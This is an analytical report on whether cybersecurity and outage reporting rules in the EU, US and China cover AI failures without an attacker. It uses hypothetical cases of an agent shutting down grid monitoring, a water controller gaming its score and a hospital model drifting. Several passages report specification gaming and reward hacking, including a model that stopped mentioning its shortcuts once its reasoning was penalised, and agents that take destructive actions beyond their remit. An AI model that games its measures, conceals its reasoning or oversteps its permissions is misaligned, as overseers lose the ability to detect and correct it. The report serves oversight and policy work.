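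An AI agent that installs a faulty change and locks customers out of their accounts closely fits that example. Under the rule, a company that provides services to banks must also tell them about a material disruption lasting four hours or more, unless it results from maintenance the company announced in advance. The exception no longer applies if the maintenance goes beyond what was announced. A supplier whose agent starts a scheduled update and then takes down something else would therefore have to tell its customers, whereas CISA's example of a contractor's honest mistake suggests that CIRCIA would not require a report.

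The agencies' first draft also covered violations of a bank's own security policies, but they removed that part after commenters complained that such violations would rarely be serious. The rule therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that ignores the bank's instructions but damages nothing, or a near miss that does no actual harm to a system or its information.

A bank does not have to give the cause. It can notify its regulator by email or phone, without a form, and only has to say that a notification incident has occurred. The agencies wanted an early alert and thought that requiring analysis would delay it. That is a reasonable trade-off for a regulator that already supervises the bank and can follow up. But the notice alone could leave the regulator knowing only that a bank had an outage.

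### Telephone outages and grid disturbances

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, has collected outage reports for decades. Its rules define an outage as a significant degradation in users' ability to establish and maintain a channel of communications, resulting from a failure or degradation in a provider's network. This covers outages caused by a cut cable, a software bug or a technician's mistake. The provider must file a final report giving the root cause.

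In February 2024, a configuration error during a routine change cut off AT&T's mobile customers across the United States for more than 12 hours. The FCC found that the outage blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the emergency number 911, and published an account of the failures in testing and review that let the error through. If an AI agent had made the same change, AT&T would have had the same duty to report, and the FCC could have investigated in the same way.

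For electricity, whether an AI failure that is not a breach must be reported depends largely on the rule. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by a consultancy that works with utilities, reports that Congress's audit office counted 19 federal cybersecurity regulations for energy. Only two of them require incident reports. One is CIP-008, a NERC standard that covers only malicious acts and suspicious events. NERC received only sixteen reports in the standard's first four years, and none met the standard's full definition of a reportable incident.

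The other is the Department of Energy's disturbance form, DOE-417 (formerly OE-417). It covers cyber events and physical attacks, but also effects on the grid, such as large losses of power, whatever their cause. Another NERC standard, EOP-004, has a similar list. Both lists include the complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for 30 minutes or more. EOP-004 fits Case A better than CIP-008 does, but a survey of cyber rules could easily overlook it because it is a reliability standard.

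### China's 2025 measures

China's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to organisations that run networks in the country. China Law Library's unofficial translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, defines an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. The definition covers human actions and natural disasters as well as cyberattacks. A translation in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, lists "software or hardware defects or failures" among the causes and includes harm to business applications.

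The duty to state a cause is stricter than in the US rules. If a serious incident affects critical infrastructure, the operator must report it within one hour and include a preliminary analysis of the causes. An operator that cannot assess the causes in time gets another 24 hours. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must also explain the causes it identified and who was responsible. The required contents include leads on possible attackers, but the operator must cover causes even if there was no attacker.

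The table compares the rules on these two points. In all of them, a fault or an operator's mistake can qualify.

| Rule | Kind of event | Must the report give a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Data or a digital service is compromised | Suspected malice first, probable root cause later |
| DORA | An unplanned event compromises system security and harms data or services | Root cause in the final report |
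| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | An essential service is disrupted or could be | Whatever is available |
| US bank rule | Harm to a system or its data disrupts or degrades banking | No |
| FCC outage rules | Users' ability to communicate is significantly degraded | Root cause in the final report |
| EOP-004 | A listed grid event occurs | No |
| DOE-417 | A listed grid event, cyber event or attack occurs | Known or suspected cause |
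| China's measures | Harm to systems or data affects the country, society or the economy | Preliminary analysis, then a full account |

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent test of these rules came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, and many needed manual repair. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. There was no attacker, but the outage was a security incident under the definitions in NIS2 and the US bank rule because the affected systems had lost their availability. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, had written that morning that it was "not a security incident or cyberattack".

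Half of the rules in the table did not yet apply. EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive into national law, DORA followed in January 2025, and China's measures came after that. The US bank rule was already in force, and a bank whose staff and customers lost access to its systems would have matched the rule's example of a failed upgrade or change. Notices under the rule are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks sent one.

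The FCC's rules were also in force, but a rule can apply whatever the cause and still exclude a serious failure for other reasons. Emergency call centres in several US states had trouble that day. The FCC's rule on 911 outages covers a loss of communications to a call centre and excludes failures on the centre's own premises, so a telephone company would not have had to report the crash of a dispatcher's computer.

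The airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In August it told investors in an SEC filing that the disruption had cost it roughly $380 million in revenue and $170 million in expenses. CrowdStrike also made a filing, but neither company used the SEC form's item for material cybersecurity incidents. They could have argued for using it, given the SEC's view that accidents generally count as unauthorised. A company that sees no attacker apparently tends to treat an outage as an ordinary business problem, even where the regulator reads its rule more broadly. This is an argument for rules like the banking agencies', which expressly include faults.

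The outage also shows how little an affected company may know about the cause. CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch in its software. The update used 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have and crashed Windows. A hospital or bank could have reported within hours that a CrowdStrike update had crashed its computers, but not that a mismatch was the cause. Many reports naming the same supplier would still have shown a regulator that the outages had a common source. But after an AI failure, a customer that did not know the product used AI, or that the AI was at fault, might report only that a supplier's product had stopped working.

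### What the forms record about cause

These rules let a company report an AI failure fully and on time without mentioning AI, because none of the reporting forms and content lists described above has a field for it.

DORA has the most detailed form, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025). The final report begins with a "high-level classification of root causes", which has five options: malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external events (including failures by suppliers). More detailed classifications follow, with a space for other types.

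Suppose an AI agent deletes a bank's customer database while tidying up old files. The bank could report the cause as system failure, because software malfunctioned, or as process failure, because nobody was monitoring the agent. If an engineer had given the agent too many permissions, the bank could choose human error, much as Amazon blamed user error for the outage involving its agent Kiro. If the agent came from a supplier, the bank could also justify choosing an external event. Four banks could truthfully report the same failure in four different ways, and a supervisor counting the reports would see a mix of familiar problems, with no sign that an AI agent was involved in all of them.

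The DOE-417 form has boxes for known or suspected causes, including physical attack, cyber event, equipment failure, weather, operator action, "unknown" and "other". The transmission company in Case A could tick "other" and describe the agent, or tick "operator action" and leave the reader to assume that a person had made a mistake. The EOP-004 form has less room for a cause, because it is mainly a list of events to tick and the written description is optional. FCC reports give causes and indicate whether the provider suspects malicious activity. This helps separate attacks from faults, but not AI faults from other faults.

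A dedicated field would be most useful in the hundreds of smaller reports that nobody follows up, which matter most for spotting a fault that many companies share. For a national outage, a free-text description is probably enough, because a conscientious company would mention the agent there and regulators can ask questions. The FCC's investigation of AT&T shows how much they can find out when they do. A company also has some choice about how far back to trace a "root cause". An agent's mistake usually has an earlier cause in somebody's decision about permissions or testing, and a company can name that decision without being dishonest.

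It would be more reliable to ask separately whether an AI system took or recommended the action that led to the incident. The company could answer without deciding whether the AI was to blame, although it might not know the answer.

The question is somewhat urgent in the EU because the AI Act leaves part of its incident reporting to existing sector rules. If a sector's form has no place to record AI involvement, the authorities may receive the legally required report without learning what they need from it.

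### Cases A to C on the kind of event alone

**Case A qualifies easily.** A European grid operator would have an incident under NIS2 because its control room lost a service it depends on. In the United States, both electricity lists include a complete loss of monitoring that lasts at least 30 minutes, and this one lasted 40. None of these rules makes an exception for a company's own agent. Unlike under CIRCIA, the company still has to report after it finds the agent's command in the logs, and it can then give a better account of what happened. Under EOP-004, however, it could meet its obligation by ticking the box for loss of monitoring, without mentioning the agent.

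**Case B is arguably reportable in Europe, but this is doubtful elsewhere.** The water controller was available for all nine weeks, and its data was genuine and unaltered. To call this an incident under NIS2, a regulator would have to argue that the controller's *service* lost its integrity because it no longer kept the whole network's water on target. That reading is possible but strained, since integrity in security law usually refers to improper changes. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive fits better. Supplying safe drinking water is an essential service, and if the water drifted far enough to disrupt that service, the state of the computers would not matter. However, the utility would still have to treat nine weeks of normal operation as an "event".

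China's definition requires harm to systems, data or applications, but here the harm is to the water. None of the US rules in this section covers water utilities. US drinking-water law requires utilities to report breaches of quality standards whatever the cause, but they identify breaches by taking samples. If the utility takes its official samples at the same points that determine the controller's score, the results will look fine.

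**Case C mostly falls outside these rules, even though they don't require proof of an intrusion.** The hospital's model is running and its data is intact, but the model has lost accuracy, which is not one of the properties that NIS2 protects. The US bank rule refers to "degraded" operations, but it applies only if there is actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A bank's fraud-detection model can decline in the same way as the hospital's, and gradually missing more fraud doesn't obviously cause that kind of harm.

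A slow decline is also hard to describe as an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and found that rules built around discrete events miss "standing conditions", which are continuing harms, each one small, with no clear beginning or end. The paper points to DORA as a partial remedy for small harms that accumulate, because it makes financial firms assess related incidents together if they share a root cause. Extending this duty to hospitals would probably not cover Case C, because each event a firm combines under DORA must already be an ICT-related incident, and the model's failure to flag a patient is not one.

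## What counts as damage, and how much is enough

A rule that ignores the cause of a failure still applies only if the failure did enough damage to something the law protects. In Case A a system stopped, which counts as damage under every rule, so only the amount is in doubt. In Cases B and C the water controller and the hospital model performed badly, but nothing stopped and nobody changed any data. It is unclear whether poor performance alone counts as damage under security law.

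### Changed data, altered systems and wrong behaviour

CISA's proposed rule takes its definitions of integrity and availability from the standards institute NIST. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", which includes ensuring that information is authentic and that its sender cannot disown it. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

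People use "loss of integrity" for several different problems. With the water controller, it could mean that someone has improperly changed the data, by editing the sensor readings, or the system, by rewriting the scoring rule or installing a different model. In Case B neither has happened, and the controller doses the water wrongly while running exactly as the utility installed it.

CISA's definition clearly covers edited readings. It almost certainly covers a rewritten controller too, because a model's settings are information stored on a computer, and CISA says an intruder who modifies any information on a system has caused a loss of the system's integrity. It is much less clear whether the definition covers wrong behaviour by an unaltered system.

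One argument for including such failures relies on NIST's separate glossary entry for *system* integrity, the quality a system has when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner", free from unauthorised manipulation. The hospital installed its model to flag 80% of deteriorating patients and it now flags 60%, so "impaired" seems a fair description. The water utility's controller gets a good score without keeping water safe everywhere, as the utility wanted, so it is arguably not performing its intended function.

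EU law also gives some support for treating data as compromised when an honest mistake makes it incorrect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines when an incident at a digital company is serious enough to report under NIS2. Companies that run the domain name system, the internet's address book, must report compromised data, but they are exempt if the records of only a few domain names "are not correct because of misconfiguration". That exemption would be unnecessary if data made incorrect by mistake could never count as compromised.

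The argument against including wrong behaviour is that a loss of integrity requires a change. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which contains DORA's thresholds, describes lost integrity as "non-authorised modification of data that has rendered it inaccurate or incomplete". When the hospital model wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the rating is inaccurate from the start, and nobody has modified it. A misconfigured domain record is different, because a correct value existed and someone entered the wrong one. NIST's phrase about manipulation can also be read as requiring that manipulation caused the impairment.

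Another difficulty is that models make mistakes even when they work as intended. The hospital model missed 20 patients a month at validation. If each wrong prediction counted as a loss of integrity, the hospital would have had 20 such losses in its first month with a model it had good reason to trust. By the same standard, most software bugs would also be security incidents.

The wording of CIRCIA and DORA better supports the narrow reading. NIS2 is more open, because it protects the integrity of services as well as data. If a regulator wanted to include wrong behaviour, Case C would be easier to cover than Case B. The hospital in Case C has a validated sensitivity of 80%, so the regulator could define the loss as a fall below that figure, which would leave out the ordinary 20 misses a month. The water controller in Case B has no such benchmark, so the regulator would have to reconstruct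 what the utility had meant by its score.

Availability doesn't cover either case well. "Reliable" in NIST's definition describes access to information, and doctors could always get the model's ratings. Under the European Commission's NIS2 regulation, a service has limited availability when it is considerably slower than average or lacks some of its functions. A model that gives wrong answers promptly therefore doesn't have limited availability.

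### CIRCIA's four impact tests

Under the CIRCIA proposal, a cyber incident is substantial, and so reportable, if it leads to any one of these effects:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems and processes;
3. a disruption of the company's ability to do business, run industrial operations, or deliver goods or services;
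4. unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, other outside provider or supply chain.

The safety test fits wrong behaviour best, because it does not mention integrity or availability. CISA adopts NIST's definition of safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and says that "operational systems and processes" include more than operational technology. A hospital's routine for spotting deteriorating patients seems to be such a process. CISA's examples of likely reportable incidents include the transmission of false emergency alerts, and a system that sends them is running but doing the wrong thing.

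Cases B and C could therefore be serious enough for CIRCIA, but they have already failed its authority condition. Wrong behaviour can make an event a substantial cyber incident only if the event also meets that condition.

None of the four tests includes a number. CISA says that "substantial" depends on factors such as the type, volume, impact and duration of a loss. A small disruption to a critical system may be reportable when a large one to an unimportant system is not. CISA would not normally expect a report about a public website that goes down for a few minutes, but it would expect one about an incident that disrupts a grid control system performing a reliability task. It gives no minimum duration for the grid disruption. On damage alone, Case A would probably qualify at either 25 or 40 minutes.

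CISA can raise these thresholds but cannot lower them, since it treats the effects Congress listed in the statute as a minimum.

### Actual and potential harm

Congress left merely imminent harm out of CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident, and CISA reads the law as also requiring that one of the four effects has actually occurred. A company therefore doesn't have to report an attack that a firewall stops in time. The safety test is slightly less strict, because an incident that makes a toxic release more likely has already affected safety, even if nothing leaks.

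NIS2 goes further because it also covers incidents that could cause serious harm, even if they haven't. In its regulation for digital companies, the European Commission counts an incident as significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" a large financial loss, a death or considerable damage to someone's health. That regulation doesn't cover grid operators or hospitals, but the directive has similar wording for everyone it covers. No customer lost power in Case A, but a failure that leaves control room staff unable to see the state of their lines is plausibly capable of causing severe disruption. A European operator would have good reason to report the failure even if it lasted only 25 minutes, unless national rules set a higher threshold.

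However, an event must already have compromised data or a service to be an incident, so "capable of causing" does not cover every near miss. If the monitoring system in Case A had rejected the agent's shutdown command, nothing would have stopped, and neither CIRCIA nor NIS2 would require a report.

An attacker's failed attempt can be reportable when a similar failed action by an AI agent is not. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* has a category for attempts to compromise important grid control systems, which must be reported within one calendar day. But the category covers only a "Cyber Security Incident", which must be malicious or suspicious, as under CIP-008. If a utility's own agent sent a command that was rejected, and the utility understood why the agent had sent it, the utility would not have to report the event under this category.

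### The figures in EU law

The NIS2 regulation applies to cloud providers, data centres, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of digital company. Each must report any incident that costs or could cost it more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The European Commission also sets thresholds for each service. A cloud provider must report if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over one million of them, whichever is smaller.

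NIS2's definition of an incident does not require malice, but the threshold for reporting compromised data at cloud providers and data centres depends on whether they suspect it. If a maintenance agent at a cloud provider with ten million EU users corrupts the files of 200,000 of them, the provider need not report the incident on this ground, because 2% of users is below the 5% threshold. If the provider suspected that an attacker had corrupted the same files, it would have to report the incident however few users were affected. Data centre companies have to report an incident on the ground of compromised data only if they suspect malice. An AI failure can still be reportable because of its cost or its effect on people's health.

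DORA has a similar tilt. An incident must first affect a financial firm's critical services. It is then automatically "major", and reportable, if someone maliciously gained access in a way that may lead to data losses. Any other incident has to meet at least two of the six thresholds that the European Commission set:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of counterparties; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterparty the firm has identified as relevant |
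| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system that supports critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data losses | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
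| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Suppose a bank's AI agent restarts a payment server at noon on payday. If the service is down for three hours and 12% of clients cannot pay, the incident meets two thresholds and the bank must report it. If the service is down for 90 minutes and 8% of clients cannot pay, the incident meets neither threshold. The bank would then have to report it only if it met two others, for example by costing more than €100,000 and meeting the reputation threshold by appearing in the news. Sudden failures are much more likely to make the news than slow ones, so the reputation threshold probably catches few cases of quiet degradation.

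### User-minutes, megawatts and blank screens

The Federal Communications Commission's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) measures telephone outages in user-minutes, the length of the outage in minutes multiplied by the number of users it potentially affects. Under the general threshold, an outage is reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches at least 900,000 user-minutes. A 30-minute outage must therefore potentially affect at least 30,000 users (900,000 ÷ 30), while a three-hour outage needs only 5,000 (900,000 ÷ 180). A 29-minute outage that affects a million users is not reportable under this test, even though it totals 29 million user-minutes.

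US electricity companies have several reporting thresholds, and the main ones on the Department of Energy's form are listed below. "Firm load" is demand that a utility has committed to supply.

| Event | Minimum | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled loss of firm load | 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| The same, for companies with a peak demand of 3,000 megawatts or less | 200 megawatts for 15 minutes | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
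| Customers lose power | More than 50,000 for 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre | 30 continuous minutes | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |
| Cyber event that interrupts grid operations | None | 1 hour |
| Cyber event that could affect the grid's adequacy or reliability | None | 6 hours |

Case A involved no loss of load or customers, so whether it must be reported depends on the control-centre threshold. It lasted 40 minutes, ten minutes over that threshold. The department's public log, the *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019), records a similar real incident, a complete loss of monitoring or control in New Hampshire on 12 January. It lasted 138 minutes, from 7:20 to 9:38 in the evening, and the log lists zero for both lost load and affected customers.

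It makes sense to require a report even when no one loses power. In August 2003 a software fault, with no intruder involved, silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their grid was failing. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

If the agent's shutdown in Case A had lasted 25 minutes, it would not have met the 30-minute threshold. Two 25-minute shutdowns in one evening would not meet it either, even though the operators would lose sight of the system for 50 minutes in total, because the minutes must be continuous. The loss must also be complete, so one that left a single screen working might not count.

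The last row of the table could also require a report, since it has no minimum duration and covers potential harm. The department's instructions describe a cyber event as one on a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the electrical system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. A 25-minute shutdown by an agent fits that description reasonably well, but the next sentence of the instructions calls such an event a "cyber-attack", and the agent did not attack anything. A cautious company might report the shutdown, but most would probably not, because it was not an attack and fell five minutes short of the minimum duration elsewhere in the table.

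### Why regulators set high thresholds

High thresholds keep routine faults out of incident reports. Computers fail constantly in hospitals and power companies, and staff usually fix them before anyone outside notices. An agency that received a report on every failure would have to search thousands of reports for the few that mattered. CISA defends its impact tests on this ground, saying they make clear that companies need not report "routine or minor" incidents.

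Companies think the thresholds are still too low. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, commenters feared that the definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, a complaint participants also made at the town halls. These companies have an interest in reporting less, but they may still be right about the volume of reports.

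This reason applies with some force to AI, because many models in regular use lose a little accuracy as the world changes. A duty to report any loss would apply to much of the industry most of the time. Gomez and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for continuing harms, which make the trigger meaningless if they always require a report and stay invisible if they never do.

Fixed numbers are also easier to apply than CISA's factors. An engineer working at three in the morning can tell whether 30 minutes have passed but may struggle to decide whether a loss is "substantial". The disadvantage is that a company can fall just under a fixed threshold, and an AI agent that repeatedly makes the same small mistake can stay under it for a long time.

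### Harm that accumulates

A threshold that applies to each event separately misses harm spread over many events. Suppose a telephone company's AI agent restarts part of the network every night, cutting off 200,000 users for 20 minutes. Each restart causes 4 million user-minutes of lost service, more than four times the general threshold, but doesn't meet the test because it lasts less than 30 minutes. After 30 nights, the unreported total is 120 million user-minutes.

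DORA's rule on related incidents is a partial remedy. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and together meet the usual criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest and some others are exempt. The European Commission reasoned that repeated incidents can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

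The rule that counts repeated incidents together works well for an agent that keeps making the same mistake. If a bank's agent crashes the payment service five times between January and May, for 30 minutes and at a cost of €25,000 each time, each crash is well below the limits of two hours and €100,000. Together the crashes total 2.5 hours and €125,000, which exceeds both limits, so the bank must report. This assumes that regulators add up the downtime, which the word "collectively" suggests but the regulation does not spell out.

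The NIS2 regulation has a weaker version of this rule. It also combines incidents that have the same root cause and occur within six months, but the European Commission limited it to financial loss, so downtime and harm to customers' health are not added up. If a cloud provider's agent took a service offline five times for 25 minutes each, the provider would have to report only if its combined losses exceeded €500,000 or 5% of turnover.

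Some evidence suggests that grouping incidents helps. When Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria, small harms from sexualised deepfakes and from conversations with chatbots reached the level for escalation only after the researchers assessed them as a group. But the paper also says that neither harm reached the required severity in any single category, which makes the result less clear. A rule that adds up events can still lack a severity scale suited to their combined harm.

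Grouping incidents would not bring Case C under DORA, because DORA would not cover the hospital and each event that a firm combines must already be an ICT-related incident. If a regulator waived both conditions and treated each patient the model missed because its performance had declined as a small incident, the incidents would all have the same root cause, and there would be far more than two within six months.

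Whether the total met the 10% threshold for affected clients would depend on whom the hospital counted as clients:

- If it counted only the patients who really were deteriorating, there would be 600 in six months. From month two to month seven the model misses an extra 67.5 of them, which is 11.25%. The total would pass the threshold in month seven.
- If it counted everyone the model monitors, say 2,000 patients a month, there would be 12,000 in six months. The same 67.5 patients are about 0.6% of them. Even from month three to month eight, when there are 82.5 extra misses, the share stays below 1%.

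The second count is closer to DORA's wording, which refers to all clients using the service. A model that monitors many healthy people to find a few sick ones will nearly always look acceptable on that measure, even if it misses most of the sick people.

The missing start time is the smaller obstacle, because the European Commission lets a firm that cannot tell when an incident began measure its duration from the moment of detection, or from an earlier trace in its logs. The larger obstacle is that nobody can identify the 90 extra misses individually. In month eight the model misses 40 patients, and a model still working at 80% would have missed 20 of them, but nothing shows which 20. A rule that joins separate incidents cannot be applied to the 90 extra misses, because that figure is only a difference between two rates.

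A threshold could instead apply to the rate. Gomez and colleagues point out that financial firms already monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate them when they exceed a set tolerance. If the hospital set its tolerance at a ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity from validation, the model would reach it in month four, after 25 extra misses instead of 90. But the hospital would know this only if it measured the model's sensitivity every month, which none of the thresholds above requires.

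## When the operator has to know

Reporting deadlines usually start when the operator learns of a failure, so a failure that nobody notices can continue for months without anyone missing a deadline.

### What starts the clock

The main rules describe the starting point in different words.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours |
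| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident |
| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| US bank rule | Determining that a notification incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| NERC CIP-008 | Determining that an incident is reportable | 1 hour |
| SEC | Determining that an incident is material | 4 business days |
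| FCC outage rules | Discovering a reportable outage | 2 hours for most telephone companies |

A company can believe an incident has occurred well before it has determined that one has. The US bank regulators first proposed to start the reporting deadline from a good-faith belief, but changed this to a determination after commenters called the belief standard too subjective. CISA kept "believes", the word Congress had chosen, and said it expected the preliminary analysis to take hours, not days.

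These differences matter in Case A, where the company knows about the failure immediately but doesn't know its cause, but they matter little in Cases B and C, where the operator suspects nothing.

### When the system games the measure

Operators usually learn of a failure from a measurement, such as an alarm or a test result. Specification gaming is hard to notice because the system has learned to do well on the measurement that would otherwise reveal the problem. In Case B, that measurement is the number of alarms.

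A training run at Google shows how this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Developers read this reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, partly to find out whether the model cheated. The model could now reduce its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

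*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's longer safety report. During training, the model used 61% fewer terms associated with shortcuts, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google took this as evidence that the penalty had caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

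If the signs in the solutions track the real number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end. The model would mention about 80 of them, down from about 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would record an improvement of about 10%, although the total had grown by a quarter.

This was a small training run that formed no part of any production model, and it provides no evidence of how often deployed systems game their measures. At a water plant, a dosing controller may not write out any reasoning, and a utility that buys a finished model does not train it this way. The run does show that a useful source of evidence can become misleading once it affects the score. Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions. A utility would likewise need water samples from places that don't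 affect the controller's score.

A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training does not penalize it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports experiments on openly available models, in some cases with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Models trained with that penalty learned to game their tasks while their written reasoning described solving the problem. A transmission company that reads its agent's explanation of a shutdown should therefore check it against the commands in the logs.

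### When the right answer comes late

Quiet degradation is hard to detect for a different reason. The hospital in Case C can't know that its model now catches 60% of deteriorating patients instead of 80% without a reliable record of which patients deteriorated. That record takes time to compile, and for some patients it may never exist.

The best-known hospital model to perform poorly without most of its users knowing is one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This is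 the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

The study showed that a model could spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published a result like this. It did not show drift, because nobody had established that the model once worked better on those patients. Other hospitals could not assume the figure applied to them, because external tests of the same model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

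People can disagree about whether a model is failing even when they have the records. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. If its supplier can cite a different definition and a better score, a hospital may reasonably hesitate to conclude that it has an incident.

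Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same four systems. Yet Epic said more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the critical study. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

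Their definition of sepsis counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture, such as a blood sample, and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected of having an infection does not count as a case. If staff come to rely on a model to prompt those tests, a model that misses more patients could also lead to fewer recorded cases, so its measured sensitivity would fall by less than its real sensitivity.

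#### Two kinds of drift

Hospitals can detect some drift without waiting for outcomes. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, in which patients change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes.

Case C is mainly covariate shift. The hospital could detect it by comparing the ages and laboratory results of this month's patients with those in the training data. The comparison would not measure how many patients the model now misses, and many such changes do no harm. Concept drift is harder to detect. If a new treatment changed which test results precede a crisis, the patients could look the same as before, and the hospital could learn that the model had become worse only from their outcomes.

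#### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration already collects reports on faulty medical devices, including those that use AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one of these if it happened again. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. None of the 943 reports gave the event's location, and almost a third lacked its date.

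Babic and colleagues found no way to report either kind of drift, because neither is an "adverse event" under the FDA's system. In their example, a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives the same score to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but a report about any one patient would not show it. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find unhelpful, in which case the manufacturer never hears of the problem.

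The small number of reports does not prove that many failures went unreported, because nobody knows how often each device was used. Babic and colleagues also caution that a product with many reports may simply have a diligent manufacturer. The structure of the reporting system is stronger evidence, because the system collects individual events and has no way to record a change in a rate.

### Who notices first, and what they call it

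When automated monitoring misses an AI failure, a person may still catch it. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. They found that engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% figure as a sign of gaps in monitoring.

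The age of the services probably explains part of the difference, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One monitor, for example, raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour, but a call that returns a confident wrong answer would not count as a failure. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 14.5% involved invalid output from a service that appeared to be running normally.

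The 38.3% figure describes who noticed first, and it covers only incidents that somebody noticed, so it does not estimate how many failures go undetected. It also comes from services whose customers read the output and complain when it is nonsense. Few people ever look at the chemical doses a water controller sets, so an infrastructure operator probably cannot count on customers to report failures.

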